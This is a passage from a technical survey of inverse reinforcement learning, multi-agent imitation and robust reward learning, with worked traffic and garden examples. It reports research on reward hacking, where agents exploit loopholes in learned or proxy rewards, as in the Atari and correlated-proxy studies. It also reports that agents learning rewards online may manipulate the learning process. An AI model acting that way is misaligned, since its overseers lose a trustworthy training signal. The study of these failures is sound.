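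They tested the method on artificial players who followed the softmax rule exactly. In a single-state game with two identifiable weights, the error shrank at about the predicted rate as the sample grew from a thousand to a million. In another game, the players' behaviour did not determine the six weights. The estimated payoffs never converged to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them converged to the true equilibrium.

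A Markov game with four states, five actions per player and six time steps gave these averages over 100 repetitions:

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in equilibrium policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times the data, the policy error fell by a factor of 2.9 and the reward error by only 1.7, compared with 3.2 if errors shrank with the square root of the sample size. An observer could therefore predict play in this game very well while being quite wrong about the rewards, which would matter if the rules or the dynamics changed.

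### Why a perfect copy can be easy to exploit

An observer could copy the players without inferring their payoffs. With a single agent, the copy succeeds if it earns as much as the demonstrator. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, show that earning as much is not enough in a game. Their example is a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from an earlier app's recommendations. The value gap is the most that any driver loses if everyone follows the new app instead of the old one. Regret is the most that any driver could gain by ignoring the app while the others follow it, and the regret gap is the difference in regret between the two apps.

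Suppose a side street is quick when it is empty. If a driver turned into it, the old app would send others the same way, so the detour never saved time and nobody took it. The record therefore contains no example of the app responding like this. The new app can match every recorded recommendation, and give drivers who follow its recommendations exactly the same trips, yet leave the side street empty for anyone who tries it.

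Tang and colleagues prove that learned policies can match exactly how often the demonstrators take each action in each state and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the task. With one agent, the regret gap is equivalent to the gap in expected reward. In a game, regret also depends on how the demonstrators would have responded if someone had deviated, which the demonstrations may never show.

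Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) show in *Matching Multiple Experts* that exact copying recovers the equilibrium if the demonstrators visit every state. Even then, matching only how often each state occurs is not enough. They construct a cooperative game with three states in which a copy visits every state as often as the demonstrators do but takes the wrong actions. With γ = 0.9, one player could gain at least 16.7 by changing policy, where the largest possible difference is 20.

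### When a record of play is enough

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how much data cloning needs in two-player zero-sum games. They measure success by the Nash gap, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. With N recorded games, S states and at most A actions per player, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

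Nash gap ≤ C × [8 / (1 − γ)²] × √[S A ln²(2S/δ) / N]

C measures how well the record covers the states that would come up if one player switched to a best response to the copy while the other played as the expert does. It compares how often each state would come up in that play with how often it comes up in the record. A state that makes up 20% of that play and 1% of the record has a ratio of 20. The observer then needs 400 times as much data for the same bound as with a ratio of 1.

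If the switch leads to a state that never occurs in the record, C is infinite and the bound is useless. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that relies on a fixed record, whether it uses cloning or infers a reward, there is a game in which its policies stay far from equilibrium no matter how large the record is, even if the dynamics are known.

A policy copied from an expert can be exploited even if the record covers every state that a sensible opponent could reach. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game of three states. The second player chooses between a state where nobody gains and a state where the two players play a small game that favours the first. Against an expert, the second player loses by entering the small game, so it never appears in the record. A policy that copies the first player has therefore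 not learned how to play it, and an opponent can profit by entering. Records of master chess have a similar gap, because masters rarely play the openings that other masters know how to punish.

The recorded games must therefore cover the states reached by a best response to any policy that cloning might produce. If C is redefined as the worst case over all such policies, every method needs at least on the order of C/ε² recorded games to reduce the Nash gap to ε. Cloning needs on the order of C²/ε² games, with further factors for the size of the game, so no other method can improve on its dependence on ε.

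In some games, a record is enough without such coverage. Bergerault and colleagues consider experts with dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. If n players' copied policies each differ from the expert's by at most ε on average, measured by the total absolute difference in action probabilities, no player can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating. For other games, they add a term for how far a best response can move when the other players' policies change slightly. That term can reach its maximum even for a tiny change, and the observer would need to know a lot about the game to calculate it.

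### Asking the experts and using similar states

An observer who can question the experts can learn what they would do in states the demonstrations don't cover. Tang and colleagues propose asking what the expert would recommend after every possible deviation, but the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. MURMAIL, from *Learning Equilibria from Data*, avoids this by training an opponent to seek states where the imitating policy differs most from the expert, then asking the expert about those states. In simulations, it approached equilibrium in a game where cloning failed completely. When the demonstrations covered the relevant states, cloning could work with less data than MURMAIL.

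MURMAIL's guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε⁸ questions, where ε is the permitted Nash gap, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many. MAIL-WARM, a later algorithm from Freihaut and colleagues, learns how to reach each state before collecting the expert's answers. It needs on the order of 1/ε² questions, so halving the gap takes four times as many.

An observer with a fixed record of demonstrations can still learn about unseen states if they resemble states in the record. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes states and actions by features and proves a bound that depends on coverage of features instead of coverage of states. The features must be detailed enough to represent the experts' policies, but not so detailed that every state looks unique. If all states had the same features, coverage would be perfect, but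 the learned policy could not distinguish between states. The paper also presents a neural-network method that queries the expert, and this method clearly outperformed behavioral cloning at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

### Demonstrators who teach

Unlike the players above, someone training a robot cares what it learns, and may act differently because of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the motivation with coffee. A robot that adopts a person's reward as its own may learn to drink coffee instead of making it. A robot that only watches someone make coffee efficiently also misses skills that the person could have taught it along the way.

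A small example shows why teaching can differ from acting optimally. Suppose each rose in a garden is worth w to a person and each bean plant 1 − w. The robot knows only that w is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The person plants two roses, two beans or one of each. The robot then plants 100 roses, 100 beans or 60 of each.

A person who ignores the robot plants two roses whenever w is above 0.5. On seeing two roses, the robot estimates w at 0.75 and plants 100 roses. If w is really 0.55, those 100 roses are worth 55 to the person, whereas 60 of each flower would have been worth 60. The person could instead plant one of each to show that the two are worth about the same. This loses 0.1 on the person's own planting and gains 5 on the robot's. If the robot understands the signal, planting one of each is the person's best choice for any w between about 0.40 and 0.60. An observer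 who expected only optimal choices and errors would count that choice as a small mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that pairing a demonstrator who simply maximises reward with a robot that uses IRL is generally not optimal. The best pair of policies can be found by solving a single-agent problem in which the person's reward is a hidden part of the state. The researchers expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cautions that people may find optimal teaching harder than ordinary demonstration, because they have to consider how the robot learns as well as how to do the task.

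The robot also has to know whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) analyses what happens when the learner is wrong about this. In the garden, a robot that expects teaching infers from two roses that w is above 0.60, and estimates it at 0.80. If the person was just planting what they liked best, the correct estimate is 0.75, so the robot overestimates how much they prefer roses.

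## Choosing a policy when the reward stays uncertain

An observer often has to give advice before it can identify a single reward from the evidence. Suppose roadworks have raised the jam rate on the short road to 0.6, and the observer has seen only the driver's trips from before the roadworks. Those trips fit several costs, including L = 1 with c = 1.4, L = 3 with c = 2, and L = 13 with c = 5. The short road's advantage per trip, c − 0.6L, is 0.8 if L = 1, 0.2 if L = 3 and −2.8 if L = 13.

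### Four rules for one decision

The table compares four ways of choosing. Regret here means the suboptimality a policy would have if a particular candidate were the true reward.

| Rule | Trips on the short road | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one candidate (L = 1) | 100% | 0.93 | 2.80 |
| Maximise the average reward | 0% | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Maximise the worst-case reward | 0% | 0.33 | 0.80 |
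| Minimise the largest regret | 22% | 0.47 | 0.62 |

According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most existing methods return an arbitrary reward that fits the data, and the user plans as if it were the true one. This is safe only if all the rewards that fit the data lead to similar policies.

The average rule assumes that the observer can weight the candidates sensibly. With equal weights, the short road's average advantage is −0.6, so L = 13 is enough to rule it out, although the other two candidates favour it. If the observer gave L = 13 a weight below about 15% and split the rest equally, the rule would favour the short road.

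The worst-case rule picks the long road because it loses at most 5, while the short road could lose 7.8. This assumes that totals under different rewards are comparable, which behaviour can't establish. Suppose that under L = 13 the driver also gets 10 from every trip, whichever road it takes. This bonus wouldn't affect the driver's choice of road, so we couldn't infer it from that choice. But L = 3 would now give the worst case, and the rule would recommend the short road.

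Adding such constants doesn't change regret, because regret compares policies under the same reward. Taking the short road with probability p has a regret of 0.8(1 − p) if L = 1 and 2.8p if L = 13, and these are equal at p = 0.22. The rule needs no weights, but it needs a limit on which candidates are included. Adding L = 30 with c = 10.1, which fits the old trips just as well, would cut p to 0.09.

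Lazzati and Metelli's robust approach generalises this rule to any use of a reward for which the observer can define a loss. It also gives the largest possible loss, so the observer can judge whether the data are good enough. In their example, a person called Alice prefers one policy to another by 0.39, but six pieces of feedback only narrow the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas a value picked arbitrarily from the range could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the observer can't tell from the feedback which policy Alice prefers. Their algorithm estimates such differences efficiently but doesn't choose policies, and the policy with the smallest maximum regret is generally hard to compute.

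### Averaging over every reward that fits

Minimising average regret is the same as planning with the average reward, so an observer who could average over the whole feasible set of rewards would need to plan only once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) derives this average, or centroid, for three models of the demonstrator.

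They first show that an apparently neutral prior, which gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. Their own prior limits the values of states and the advantages of actions instead, and removes this bias in the demonstrator's environment (though not necessarily in a new one). Up to scale and an added constant, the centroids are:

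- for a perfect maximiser, 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives, in each state the demonstrator visits
- for a softmax demonstrator with soft Q-values, ln π(a | s)
- for a softmax demonstrator with ordinary Q-values, ln π(a | s) minus the log-probability of the most likely action in that state

The observer can estimate all three from the record without knowing the dynamics. If the model of the demonstrator is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives an optimal policy for the true reward.

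Choosing a policy is harder in new environments. The soft version is the reward that earlier sections used to compare policies, and it includes no penalty for jams. Under it, the driver's best choice is therefore the short road at every jam rate, the opposite of the best choice under the average over the three candidates. The penalty is missing because the prior is symmetric around zero, which makes jams as likely to be pleasant as unpleasant, and the two possibilities cancel. An observer who knows that people dislike jams should put that into the prior and give up the simple formula.

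Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency to repeat what the demonstrator did. In a grid where the effects of the arrow actions were reversed, the centroid policy tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. Repeating them makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but less sense if the expert was using them to reach a particular state.

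### Rewards that fail when a policy pursues them

An inferred reward can be accurate in the states the demonstrator visited and badly wrong elsewhere. Planning makes this worse because it favours policies with high inferred reward, and some of the highest inferred rewards are overestimates. The result is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, in which the inferred reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

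*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's environments, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed correlates well with short commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down once a policy maximises speed.

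They prove that subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward with the same correlation r and obtain

true improvement ≥ r z − √(1 − r²) × √(D − z²)

Here z is how many standard deviations the new policy's average inferred reward is above the base policy's. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies spend their time.

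Suppose r = 0.9, and the new policy spends all its time in one situation with an inferred reward 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the base policy spent 20% of its time there, D = 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and the new policy is better by at least 0.77. If the base policy spent 1% of its time there, D = 99 and the bound drops to −2.94, so the new policy could be far worse even though the two rewards agree closely over the record as a whole. If the base policy never went there, the bound gives no protection.

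Staying close to the demonstrator therefore helps if the inferred reward is informative in the states the demonstrator visits, the new policy keeps to those states, and the penalty is large enough given the correlation r. An observer who never sees the true reward can't measure r and has to guess it.

How the penalty measures closeness also matters. A slight change in steering at each step barely changes a policy's action probabilities but can take a car somewhere new. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language models, penalising differences in the states and actions visited worked better than penalising differences in action probabilities. Liu and colleagues trained policies against the worst correlated reward, and these had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments.

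Language-model developers mostly use the action-probability version, known as a KL penalty, when they train a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons. It was still the most popular safeguard in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Another option is to make the reward model deliberately pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training with such a model worked better without the KL penalty than with it. Removing the penalty led to reward hacking when the reward model was an ordinary one.

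A reward that has trained one good policy may fail to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some learned rewards can't train a new policy from scratch. Researchers miss this failure if they test only the policy trained alongside the reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that produced nearly perfect behaviour in two small grids, but in a modified grid it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

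### Plans that exploit a mistaken model

When the observer has also estimated the dynamics, the planner can also exploit errors in that estimate. Suppose the driver's town has ten side streets, each of which jams on 30% of mornings, and the log contains four trips on each. There is a 94% chance that at least one street has no jams in the log. A planner that treats the logged frequencies as the true jam rates will pick such a street and expect no jams, although it is no better than the others.

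*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is nearly unavoidable. If a learned model doesn't rank all policies exactly as the real environment does, and doesn't value them all equally, then it reverses the true order of at least one pair. This holds for any sufficiently rich set of policies, including the set of all nearly optimal ones. (A reversal among nearly optimal policies does little harm, so the theorem alone doesn't show that planning will go badly.)

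The size of the possible reversal depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let H = 1/(1 − γ), and let δ be the largest error in the transition probabilities (in total variation distance). Rearranging the paper's result, the model and the environment can't both prefer opposite policies by more than

H(H − 1) / (1/δ + H − 1)

With δ = 0.01, this is 0.83 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9, but 49.7 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99. An observer with a rough model can limit the damage by planning less far ahead, but the plan will then ignore later consequences.

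The penalties for rarely tried actions are another defence, but they rule out good actions along with bad ones. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct the model instead. A judge compares two transitions generated by the model and says which is more realistic. Training then makes the chosen transition more probable under the model, using T-REX's formula with the transition's log-probability in place of its reward. The judge has to be asked about realism, because a judge asked which of two routes through a maze is better might choose the one that passes through a wall.

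RENEW asks most often about states where several copies of the model disagree. With 1,600 judgements, it raised the share of transitions that the models predicted correctly in mazes of four sizes:

| Model | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Questions spread evenly | 89.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| RENEW | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

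In the puzzle game Sokoban, spreading questions evenly made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. Comparisons are a poor substitute for ordinary data when those are available. Learning a model from scratch took about a million judgements to reach an error similar to that from 1,000 observed transitions.

The judge in these tests was a program that knew the true dynamics, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors rather than the quality of the resulting plans. The method also seems better suited to detecting impossible events than wrong probabilities. A person can see that a car shouldn't pass through a wall, but a clear road and a jam both look realistic, whether the true jam rate is 10% or 30%.

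### Choosing how cautious to be

Caution limits the harm from a wrong reward and gives up part of the possible improvement. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user set the balance. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over rewards and maximises

λ × average result + (1 − λ) × average result in the worst cases

The worst cases might be the least favourable 5% of the distribution. The result can be the policy's total reward or its gain over the demonstrator. At λ = 1 the method ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

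With equal weights on the three candidates, always taking the long road gains the driver 0.45 on average over the old 75/25 split, but loses 0.60 if L = 1. BROIL selects the long road when λ is above 0.57 and otherwise keeps the old split, whose gain over itself is always zero. But the old split has a regret of 2.1 if L = 13, so matching past behaviour is only weakly safe once the environment has changed.

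In Brown and colleagues' first test, a factory had to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but could be very high. The policy with λ = 1 never replaced any parts, while the policy with λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced the average reward but greatly improved the worst cases.

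In a second test, the demonstrator stayed on white squares in the only demonstration, so the penalty for red squares was unclear. The version of BROIL that measures gains over the demonstrator avoided red squares at low λ and took short cuts through them at high λ. Both versions did better than maximum entropy IRL and LPAL, a worst-case method from Syed and colleagues. However, Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same distribution of rewards that BROIL used for planning, so their results don't show what happens when that distribution is wrong, as it was for the driver whose false belief about jams made optimising worse than copying.

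*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that a cautious policy can imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and still do better where the distribution clearly marks some states as good or bad. For example, the observer could give useful advice to a driver who sometimes misses a turning, long before it knows L.

### Asking where the candidates disagree

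A well-chosen question can reduce the need for caution. For example, the observer could ask whether the driver would rather sit in a guaranteed jam or take the long road. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the driver would choose the jam with probability 60% if L = 1, 27% if L = 3 and 0.03% if L = 13. Asking the driver to choose between the roads at the old jam rate would be useless, since every candidate predicts the same 75%.

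If the driver chooses the jam, the short road is better by 0.61 on the updated average. If not, the long road is better by 1.09. Following the average rule after one answer cuts the expected regret from 0.33 to 0.16 per trip.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons on a larger scale. Their agent first learned to imitate an expert's play in nine games. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long. A network learned a reward from these comparisons, the agent trained on that reward, and the cycle repeated with new clips. In some runs, the researchers also labelled the expert's clips as better than the early agent's.

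The agent outperformed pure imitation in seven games and exceeded human performance in two, Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find by chance, the agent made no progress when it learned from comparisons alone. Labelling the expert's clips as better helped in these games but hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had played poorly.

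The learned rewards were safe to train on only while the comparisons continued. When the researchers froze a successful reward network and trained a new agent on it, the agent found loopholes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and its predicted reward rose as its true score collapsed. While feedback continued, annotators could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reported better results with a later method. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in three environments, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

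Most of the annotators in the Atari study were programs that knew the game score. Human annotators did clearly worse in three games, partly because they rewarded play that looked like promising exploration, which left the agent repeating the same behaviour. Choosing clips on which several reward networks disagreed, a method from earlier work, did no better than choosing clips at random. How much a targeted question helps depends on knowing where the uncertainty is, which is easy with three candidate rewards and much harder when the reward is a neural network.

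An agent that asks questions while pursuing the reward it is learning may also have an incentive to influence the answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show that such an agent may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. They propose that learning should be "unriggable", meaning that the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to maximise. A navigation app rewarded when its users seem satisfied would fail this test if it could choose questions that made them appear not to mind traffic jams.
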